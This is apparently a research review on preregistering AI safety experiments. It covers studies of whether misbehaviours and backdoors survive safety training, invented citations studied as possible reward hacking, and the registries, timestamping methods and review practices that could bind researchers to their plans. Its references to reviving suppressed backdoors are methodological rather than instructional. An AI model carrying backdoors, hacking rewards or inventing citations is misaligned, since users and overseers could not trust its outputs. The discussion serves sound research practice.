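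The plan did prevent one serious error. Partway through training, the model began writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", or the reverse. Its extraction accuracy at that point was 61.6% under exact matching and 98.8% under a rule that accepted equivalent forms. Yuan had committed to the second rule before the confirmatory runs. Both rules are defensible, and a researcher choosing between them afterwards could have reported either a collapse in accuracy or no change.

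### Forty-two predictions about a forgotten rule

A behaviour can also disappear without any safety training. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained very small language models on ordinary web text, and the models learned a simple rule, that a sentence about Sue should continue with "she". In one run, the model followed the rule in 94% of test sentences early in training. It later almost always wrote "he", the more common word, although the training text had not changed.

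Li and Sreedhar then tried to bring the rule back, using a registered definition of recovery. The rule counted as recovered if the model ended training at 80% or more on the difficult sentences, and as displaced if the model once reached 80% but finished at 60% or less. A final score in between counted as partial, and a score still moving by 20 points near the end counted as unstable. The model also had to stay above 80% on easy sentences, such as ones about Tom, so that a model that wrote "she" everywhere would not count as recovered.

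To restore the rule, they added text in which girls' names were followed by "she", at up to three times the density found in a collection of children's stories on which the rule always survived. They predicted that the rule would recover, but it didn't in any run. They had also predicted that the model's internal preference for "she" over "he" would turn positive once the density matched that of the children's stories. On average it did, but it reached only 0.16, while models that kept the rule scored between 2.4 and 3.7. Without a registered threshold, they could have called this a partial recovery. Instead, they recorded that their prediction about the internal measure had passed and their prediction about behaviour had failed.

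An obvious objection was that about a third of the extra text arrived after the rule had collapsed. After reading the first results, but before training any of the new models, Li and Sreedhar added a dated amendment to their plan that moved all the extra text to the period before the collapse. The three models finished at 17%, 36% and 66%. The last had reached 100% while the extra text was arriving, then lost the rule again when it stopped. Such a trajectory could mislead anyone who tests a suppressed misbehaviour at a single checkpoint.

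Li and Sreedhar list 42 registered predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. One of those eight concerned an attempt to destroy the rule in a different set of models by replacing "she" with "he" after girls' names. At the middle rate of replacement, the rule disappeared in all three runs, as predicted. But two unrelated language skills had also deteriorated in two of the runs, and the plan said that such damage would void the result, so they didn't count it as a pass.

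The totals are a poor overall score because some predictions were bold, others were fairly safe, and several tested the same claim in different ways. One of the safe predictions was that a trace amount of extra text would not restore the rule. The list is more useful for checking the paper's main claims. According to the abstract, one statistic about the training text predicts which rules survive. But when Li and Sreedhar ranked rules by a closely related ratio, both registered predictions failed.

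Part of the problem was the program that counted the evidence for each rule. It could recognise only names that the model stored as a single unit, and it found none of the girls' names it was searching for in the web text. A simpler count made afterwards fits the results better. Li and Sreedhar don't claim this better fit as a success and have left the simpler count to be tested later on new models.

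Li and Sreedhar had already trained those models, 18 runs on three reserved seeds, but had not evaluated any of them when they published. They will score two further predictions on these runs, once. The reserved runs took about 8 of the 36 hours of computing used for all the training, a modest amount for a test that nobody can have adjusted to fit the results. Their plan also forbids adding seeds after reading a verdict, which would have ruled out Canale's extra runs at 72 billion parameters. Those runs corrected a misleading impression, so an outright ban has a drawback. Reserved seeds would give a team the same information without letting it choose which results to recheck after seeing them.

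### Replaced questions and a failing judge

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, teaches models to invent references. The study used 900 questions and 12 published models at different stages of training. Before querying any of the models, Naboulsi registered the hypotheses, the exclusion rules, and a title to use for each of the four experiments if that experiment found nothing.

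Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi had registered a more specific prediction, that the increase would be largest on questions where inventing a source was most tempting, but this didn't happen. With 12 models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the registered size, so the failure could have been blamed on having too few models. Naboulsi then collected results from three more models that were already part of the plan, which raised the chance to 83%, and still found no such effect.

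The three extra models also changed another finding. When asked for sources, the original raw models had invented fewer citations and the post-trained models had invented more, but one of the added raw models also invented more. Naboulsi now bases the claim only on the rise in post-trained models, although the paper's introduction still describes the two groups as changing in opposite directions.

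Naboulsi's plan called for well-known legal cases from before 2023, so that every model could have seen them in training. But the program that selected the cases had no date limit, and 45 of the 100 were too recent. Following the plan's amendment procedure, Naboulsi replaced those with cases drawn at random from the same pool, and kept both versions of the question set so that readers can compare them.

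The other problem was the judge, a language model that searched the web to check whether each reference existed. During data collection it got worse at finding real works, which made real citations look invented. Naboulsi noticed this while the study was still running and had the judge score some of the answers again to measure the errors. A plan that fixes the judge's name and instructions doesn't prevent this, because the judge also depends on a search service that can change from week to week.

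Correcting a registered procedure had its clearest effect on a comparison that controlled for answer length. Models might invent more citations when asked for sources simply because they write more, so Naboulsi compared that request with one for an equally long answer. The request for sources raised the rate of invented citations by 12.6 percentage points more than the request for length did under the registered procedure, and by 28.4 points more under a corrected one. Both results support the same conclusion, but the corrected effect is more than twice as large. Naboulsi reports both figures in the abstract, so a reader who distrusts the correction can use the smaller one.

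### What broke and what survived

None of these four studies reports moving a main threshold after seeing the results. That is encouraging, because the threshold is the easiest part of a plan to adjust in one's own favour. But in *Calibrated Enough to Know*, another 2026 study, the researchers chose their equivalence margin after they knew the estimate, and they say so. The margin therefore doesn't count as a prediction, though readers can still judge whether it is reasonable.

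The software failed more often than the registered rules did. A rehearsal would probably have exposed the counter that found no names, the selection program without a date limit, and a gap in the code for a second registered study by Canale, on defending text classifiers against attacks. In that study, the frozen program calculated the wider intervals needed for several tests only for the main analysis, and Canale had to compute the others afterwards. Li and Sreedhar rehearsed one stage by writing a second scoring program from the text of the plan, without copying the first, and requiring the two to agree on invented data before running either on real results. Persistence researchers could do the same with made-up misbehaviour rates, which would test whether the code can produce every verdict in the plan without revealing whether the misbehaviour survived.

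Even a careful plan can leave some words undefined. Li and Sreedhar had predicted that damage to one rule would leave other skills unchanged "within noise", but didn't define that phrase until scoring, when they set it at five percentage points. They did so before calculating the verdicts, and the skills in question stayed at 98% or higher, so the choice didn't affect the outcome. It would have mattered more if the result had been less clear.

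Departures from a plan changed the size or certainty of a finding more often than its direction. Naboulsi's length control is one example. *IatroBench*, also from 2026, may be another, since its registered analysis supports one of the hypotheses less strongly than the analysis that replaced it. In such cases, readers still have the registered result, which later choices could not have improved.

Three of the four main studies also reported failed predictions, some more prominently than others. Yuan's title describes the result that replaced the original claim, and Naboulsi reports the failed prediction in the abstract. Li and Sreedhar mention in their abstract that they couldn't restore the rule, but give the full list of failures only in the appendix.

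None of this shows how often registered plans succeed, because these researchers chose both to register and to publish. Suppose 40 teams register plans, and 20 of them abandon the project or quietly drop the registration when the results disappoint. If the other 20 publish, readers will find only registered studies whose teams followed their plans. The deviations in such papers are also mainly those the researchers noticed and decided to report.

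The four studies were also small. Three have a single author, and Canale's project cost about $360. They show that one careful person can register a plan and largely follow it when runs are cheap. A large company that trains its own models can afford more repetitions, but it also has more people who might want to change the plan and more at stake if a dangerous behaviour turns out to have survived.

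## Can a plan bind researchers when machine learning has no registry of its own?

A plan can bind machine learning researchers only loosely. They can submit it to a general registry, which dates it and keeps a copy they can't alter. But the registry's staff can't tell whether the researchers had already run the experiment, and they don't compare the finished paper with the plan. Nobody in machine learning is responsible for making that comparison either.

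No registry for machine learning or AI safety appears to have opened by December 2026. Researchers who preregistered studies of AI models this year used general registries or kept their own dated files.

### Two general registries

The Center for Open Science reports in *Surpassing 100,000 registrations on OSF* that its Open Science Framework (OSF) has passed 100,000 registrations. Its staff don't vet the plans. According to OSF's help page *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s*, a registration takes effect when its administrator approves it by email, or automatically after 48 hours.

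A team can embargo its plan for up to four years, according to *Submit Your Draft Registration*. It can't keep a new plan private forever, because the Center ended that option in June 2015 (*Important Update to Registrations on OSF*). But the team can withdraw the plan. OSF then deletes the contents and keeps only basic details such as the title, the contributors' names and any reason they gave for withdrawing, according to *Withdraw a Registration*.

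On AsPredicted, a simpler platform, researchers answer nine questions and receive a short, dated document. The platform has no searchable directory, according to *AsPredicted*, a guide from the German economics library ZBW, so readers usually learn of a plan only if its authors share it. Simonsohn (2024), who helped design the platform, describes its safeguards in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre‑registrations Critique*: nobody can modify a registered plan, algorithms flag plans that are too similar, and plans for similar studies registered within days of each other are linked.

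Those links matter because a team could register several plans and disclose only the one whose prediction came true. If one plan predicts a recovery fraction of at least 10% and another predicts less than 10%, one of them must be right. AsPredicted would probably link the two. OSF would eventually make both public, but a plan embargoed today could stay hidden until December 2030, when few people will still care about the model.

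Since 16 November 2026, researchers have been unable to create OSF projects, the shared folders where many kept data and code. Existing projects become read-only after 19 February 2027. Registrations and embargoes continue as before, according to the Center for Open Science's *OSF Project Changes*. A team studying persistence can still register its plan on OSF, but it will have to publish its answers, code and model weights elsewhere. The Center also plans tools for reporting results against a registered plan and recording deviations from it, according to *Changes to OSF Projects*.

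### Proving that the plan came first

Many machine learning researchers don't use a registry. Instead, they keep the plan in a repository that records every change, or publish the plan's hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character.

| How researchers keep the plan | What an outsider can confirm | What the outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Dated file on their own computer | Nothing | When they wrote it and whether they changed it |
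| Private repository, released later | That the released history is consistent | Every date in it |
| Published hash | That the plan hasn't changed since the hash appeared | Anything that happened before then |
| Hash anchored in the Bitcoin ledger | That the plan existed by the time of a certain block | Whether the team wrote other plans |
| OSF registration | That the plan existed on the recorded date and, after any embargo, what it contained | Whether the team has other plans under embargo |

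Some researchers state these limits plainly. *ContextEcho* (2026), which measures how an AI model's persona drifts during long coding sessions, has 15 planning documents with published hashes. It notes that the hashes show only that the documents are intact, and that the evidence for when they were written is the dates in their headers. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) relies on file times from the researchers' own system and acknowledges that depositing the files now can't prove when they were written.

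*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tests how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. The researchers committed their plan to a private repository on 7 November 2026 and logged 20 later changes. They made 13 of these before the first live check and six afterwards but before they had seen any result for a whole group. The remaining entry records a check made after the analysis. Readers who trust the recorded times can judge each change by what the researchers knew when they made it.

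Anchoring a hash of the plan in Bitcoin removes the need to trust the researchers' clock, but anchoring takes time. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results for three steps of the study. The plans for those steps may well predate the results, but the only evidence is the researchers' own logs. A second 2026 study, *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, reports that 71 of its 76 timestamps had been recorded in a block. A team using this method should wait for the block before starting a run.

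Even a perfect timestamp shows only that a plan existed by a certain date, not that the team wrote it before collecting the data. A team could finish an experiment on Monday, register the plan on Tuesday and then call the experiment preregistered. That would be harder in a medical trial, where doctors enrol patients over months and hospitals keep their own records.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers register their prompts, settings and analysis, along with a rule for choosing a model that hasn't been released yet. When a model that fits the rule comes out, they run the test on it. The model's release date is public, so readers can see that the plan came first. The method also protects against prompts tuned to one model, because such tuning often fails to carry over to the next.

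A team studying persistence could register its training recipe, probes and threshold, then build its model organisms from the next suitable open model. But failing to reproduce the original finding on a new model wouldn't show that the finding was wrong, because in the Llama experiments, whether the same backdoor survived depended on the model and the optimizer.

An easier option is to take the training seeds from a public random number generated after registration. If training is fully deterministic, as Yuan's was, anyone with the same hardware and code can repeat a run and confirm that it used that seed. This would prove that the reported runs came after the plan, but not that the team had never tried the experiment with other seeds.

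Software can also help researchers keep to their own plan. Two studies of fluid-flow models in *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) used code that would open the sealed test data only if the plan was in the repository and unmodified. But researchers have to check that such a safeguard works. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports that an automatic check written to enforce its plans had not been connected. The part of the check meant to detect quantitative claims also found none in the paper's manuscript.

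Researchers control these safeguards, just as they control which training logs they share. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues on these grounds that preregistration fixes the plan but "does not bind the execution".

### A strict rule and a late discovery

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) report four preregistered studies of harnesses, meaning the prompts, settings and answer-reading code around a fixed model. For the first three, the only record of when they froze the plan is in their private repository. They registered the fourth on OSF at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026. That registration was under embargo until July 2027, but they ended the embargo early when they posted the paper.

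For the fourth study, they committed to treating every claim as descriptive if they recorded any deviation from the plan. They would still report each estimate and its interval, but without a verdict.

The plan required the researchers to log hashes of the exact text of every request before the first call on the replication data. Their code instead saved each list of hashes just before the requests it covered. They disclosed this in an addendum before the replication stage began, but judged that it changed nothing important and did not record it as a deviation.

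After Xu and Chen had read all the results, they had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, review their analysis report. Codex found that the change counted as a deviation under their own rule. They accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers in the report stayed the same, but five of the 12 claims, which had previously met their criteria, now had no verdict.

Under this rule, a clerical lapse carried the same penalty as a changed threshold. That gives researchers a reason to avoid calling anything a deviation, and the rule worked here only because Xu and Chen were willing to apply it. They also acknowledge that they knew the outcome when they adopted the stricter reading. A team studying persistence could instead register one list of deviations that void a verdict, such as changing the threshold, the judge or the exclusion rule, and another of deviations that need only be disclosed,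 such as a late log file.

An outsider with only the registration could not have found this deviation, because it depended on when a program had written certain files. The researchers gave the reviewer access to their repository, which is still private.

### Reviewing plans before results

Machine learning researchers have also run small trials of registered reports, which reviewers accept before the results exist. The first took place at a computer vision workshop in 2019. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted a larger pilot in 2020.

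According to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, researchers submitted ordinary papers without experimental results and described the protocol they would follow if the workshop accepted their papers. Reviewers had no scores to compare, so they had to judge the argument and the design. The organisers hoped to discourage researchers from chasing benchmark records and to stop them repeating each other's unpublished failures.

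The pilot produced a volume of 23 papers, listed in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020). Their subjects included hand pose estimation, video generation and reinforcement learning. Judging by the titles, none tested whether a trained behaviour survives later training.

In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues announced a second full round of reviews for December 2021 and said that several people had asked for one. Researchers from three of the 2020 papers gave talks, and others discussed their experience in a panel. The series appears to have stopped there. It shows that machine learning researchers can preregister their work, but nobody seems to have compared its papers with ordinary ones, so it doesn't show that preregistration made their results more reliable.

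In June 2026, *Nature* extended registered reports to every discipline it covers, including engineering, according to *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (2026). It had previously limited them to cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences. An experiment on whether misalignment survives safety training could now qualify, but only if the editors thought the question important enough for *Nature*.

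The new Alignment Journal, which began inviting selected papers in 2026, would be a more obvious venue. Its editors say negative results are in scope and they would like more of them. Most of their examples are theoretical, such as impossibility theorems and counterexamples to claimed guarantees, though they also include refutations of published results. The editors reject without review any evaluation of a model's capabilities or tendencies that lacks a theoretical or conceptual advance. They would probably reject a paper reporting only that five probes failed to revive a backdoor.

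The journal's stated scope doesn't mention registered reports. When a reader asked about accepting experiments based on their design, one of the organisers considered it a low priority because foundational work seemed less prone to publication bias than psychology. The organiser added that a single journal could hardly require preregistration, since researchers would publish elsewhere.

### Scher's proposal and Scher's doubts

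Aaron Scher considered a registry for this field in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. It would link a place to register protocols with a journal that accepted negative and neutral results. Researchers could then get a promise of publication before they ran the experiment.

Scher saw two main benefits. Researchers would waste less time repeating work that had already failed. Automated researchers might also read thousands of small null results, far more than a person could, and use them to forecast how an AI system would behave.

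But Scher came to doubt that the database was a good idea. A failed experiment is informative only if the team was competent, so somebody would have to vet the entries, and the people best able to do so may have more valuable work to do. Companies would keep some of their experiments private. The database would be useful only if many researchers took part, but writing up failures takes effort and brings little credit.

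Listing hazardous research in a registry would draw attention to it, while leaving it out could create gaps that show a novice where to look. Scher suspected that the second worry is too broad, since it would count against any clear map of the field. A researcher who registered a dangerous experiment and then published nothing might also reveal something by staying silent. These concerns apply to persistence experiments because a plan that names the probe most likely to revive a harmful behaviour is also a set of instructions for reviving it, and an embargo can keep that plan private for four years at most.

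The concern about reviewers' time is partly about money. Alignment Journal plans to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, and its organisers consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable. Reviewing the plan as well as the finished paper could double that. Canale's whole project cost about $360 in computing, so on these figures careful review would cost many times more than the runs being checked. That seems worth paying when a company will base a release on the claim, but hard to justify for every small experiment.

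A company could register a persistence experiment on its own model and still withhold what outsiders need to check whether it followed the plan. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the materials behind claims that a model is safe enough to release are routinely withheld, so the most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce.

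Scher preferred cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public support from well-known researchers for publishing them.

### What changed in medicine and psychology

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the same US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later.

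ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers increasingly had to name their main outcome in advance. In *Preregistration and Transparency*, Lakens links a fall in significant results to that requirement. The comparison can't establish the cause, because other things changed over the same decades. For example, standard treatment for heart disease improved, which left new drugs less room to help. But the fall fits the view that some earlier successes depended on choosing an outcome after seeing the data.

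In psychology, researchers have compared registered and unregistered papers from the same period. A positive result here means one that supports the hypothesis. *Preregistration in practice* summarises three such comparisons:

| Comparison | Positive results in registered work | Positive results in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues (registered reports only) | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz (all preregistered papers) | 64% | 79% |
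| Toth and colleagues (all preregistered studies) | 48% | 66% |

The gap is largest for registered reports. *Preregistration in practice* made its own comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects.

These figures suggest, but don't prove, that registering a plan does less than having someone review it and promise to publish the outcome. Many registered reports try to replicate doubtful findings, and those replications are more likely to fail regardless of who reviews them. Schäfer and Schwarz also found similar average effect sizes in registered reports (0.18) and ordinary preregistered papers (0.22), which counts against a large extra benefit from review.

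Limited evidence suggests that preregistration does not make research timid. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. The sample of papers was small and came only from psychology and neuroscience.

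### Registered plans that nobody compared with the paper

Public registration lets others check whether researchers followed their plan, and medical trials show how often this check is needed. In 2015, Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registrations or protocols. In 58 of them, outcomes were missing or had been added without explanation, and the team judged the discrepancies serious enough to warrant a letter of correction. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, though all five had endorsed reporting standards that forbid such unexplained changes.

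Whole trials can also go unpublished. Journals published 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results but only 48% of those with negative results, according to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*. Researchers could calculate these rates because companies had to register the trials with the US drug regulator, which kept its own records of the results. Nobody could do the same for persistence experiments, because machine learning has no such registry.

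In an embarrassing case for psychology, four laboratories reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 that replications of 16 new findings succeeded 86% of the time, and credited rigorous methods such as preregistration. Bak-Coleman and Devezer criticised the paper because its registration didn't mention its central analysis, and the journal retracted it in 2024. Brian Nosek and Leif Nelson, two of the best-known advocates of preregistration, were among its authors. Even experienced, well-intentioned researchers evidently need an outside check, although the critics would have had much less evidence without the registration.

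Much the same happened in a less prominent case. The *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* published a preregistered study of honesty pledges that left out several planned analyses. An outside reader compared the paper with the plan and publicly described the differences, and the authors then published a correction.

Readers are more likely to make such comparisons when the plan is short. Simonsohn condensed one low-scoring registration to 49 words and argued that the short version still ruled out all four researcher degrees of freedom simulated in *False-Positive Psychology*. The critique that gave the registration its low score had its own registration of 6,247 words.

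AI agents may reduce the work of checking, since they don't tire of long documents. Codex found a deviation that Xu and Chen had already explained away, and a conference could run a similar comparison on every submission that claims to be preregistered. That one success doesn't show how many deviations an agent would miss. An agent would also need the run logs, so the conference would have to require them along with the plan.

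### What happened with animal studies

Animal research is probably the closest comparison for model organism research. Much of it is exploratory laboratory work, and it has had its own registry, preclinicaltrials.eu, since 2018, according to *Preregistration of animal research protocols*.

The registries also suit exploratory work. *Declaration of common standards for the preregistration of animal research* explains that scientists can register a complete study, a pilot or just some of the experimental groups. A team testing whether misalignment survives safety training could likewise register its search for a probe as exploratory and its final test as confirmatory.

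*A 3-year evaluation of preclinicaltrials.eu reveals room for improvement* reports that the Dutch House of Representatives unanimously passed a motion to encourage preregistration of all animal research. The Dutch government funded preclinicaltrials.eu, and a national funder required registration in several pilot programmes. Yet Jeffers, MacLellan and colleagues (2023), in *A call to implement preclinical study registration in animal ethics review*, described uptake of preregistration as minimal.

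Economists had a similar experience with their registry for randomised trials. Abrams, Libgober and List found in 2020 that more than 90% of trials were never registered, and that only about half of those that were had been registered before the experiment began. The registry accepts finished trials, but the paper's model suggests that refusing late entries could lead more researchers to register, so a new registry for AI safety should probably refuse them from the start.

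Even a well-designed registry for persistence experiments would therefore probably stay mostly empty without a requirement to use it. Jeffers and colleagues propose attaching registration to the ethics approval that animal researchers need before they can begin. Nobody needs such approval to fine-tune a language model. The nearest equivalents to ethics boards are organisations that supply something researchers want, such as grants, computing time or conference places. A funder could, for example, hold back part of a grant until the team has published a verdict on every comparison it registered.
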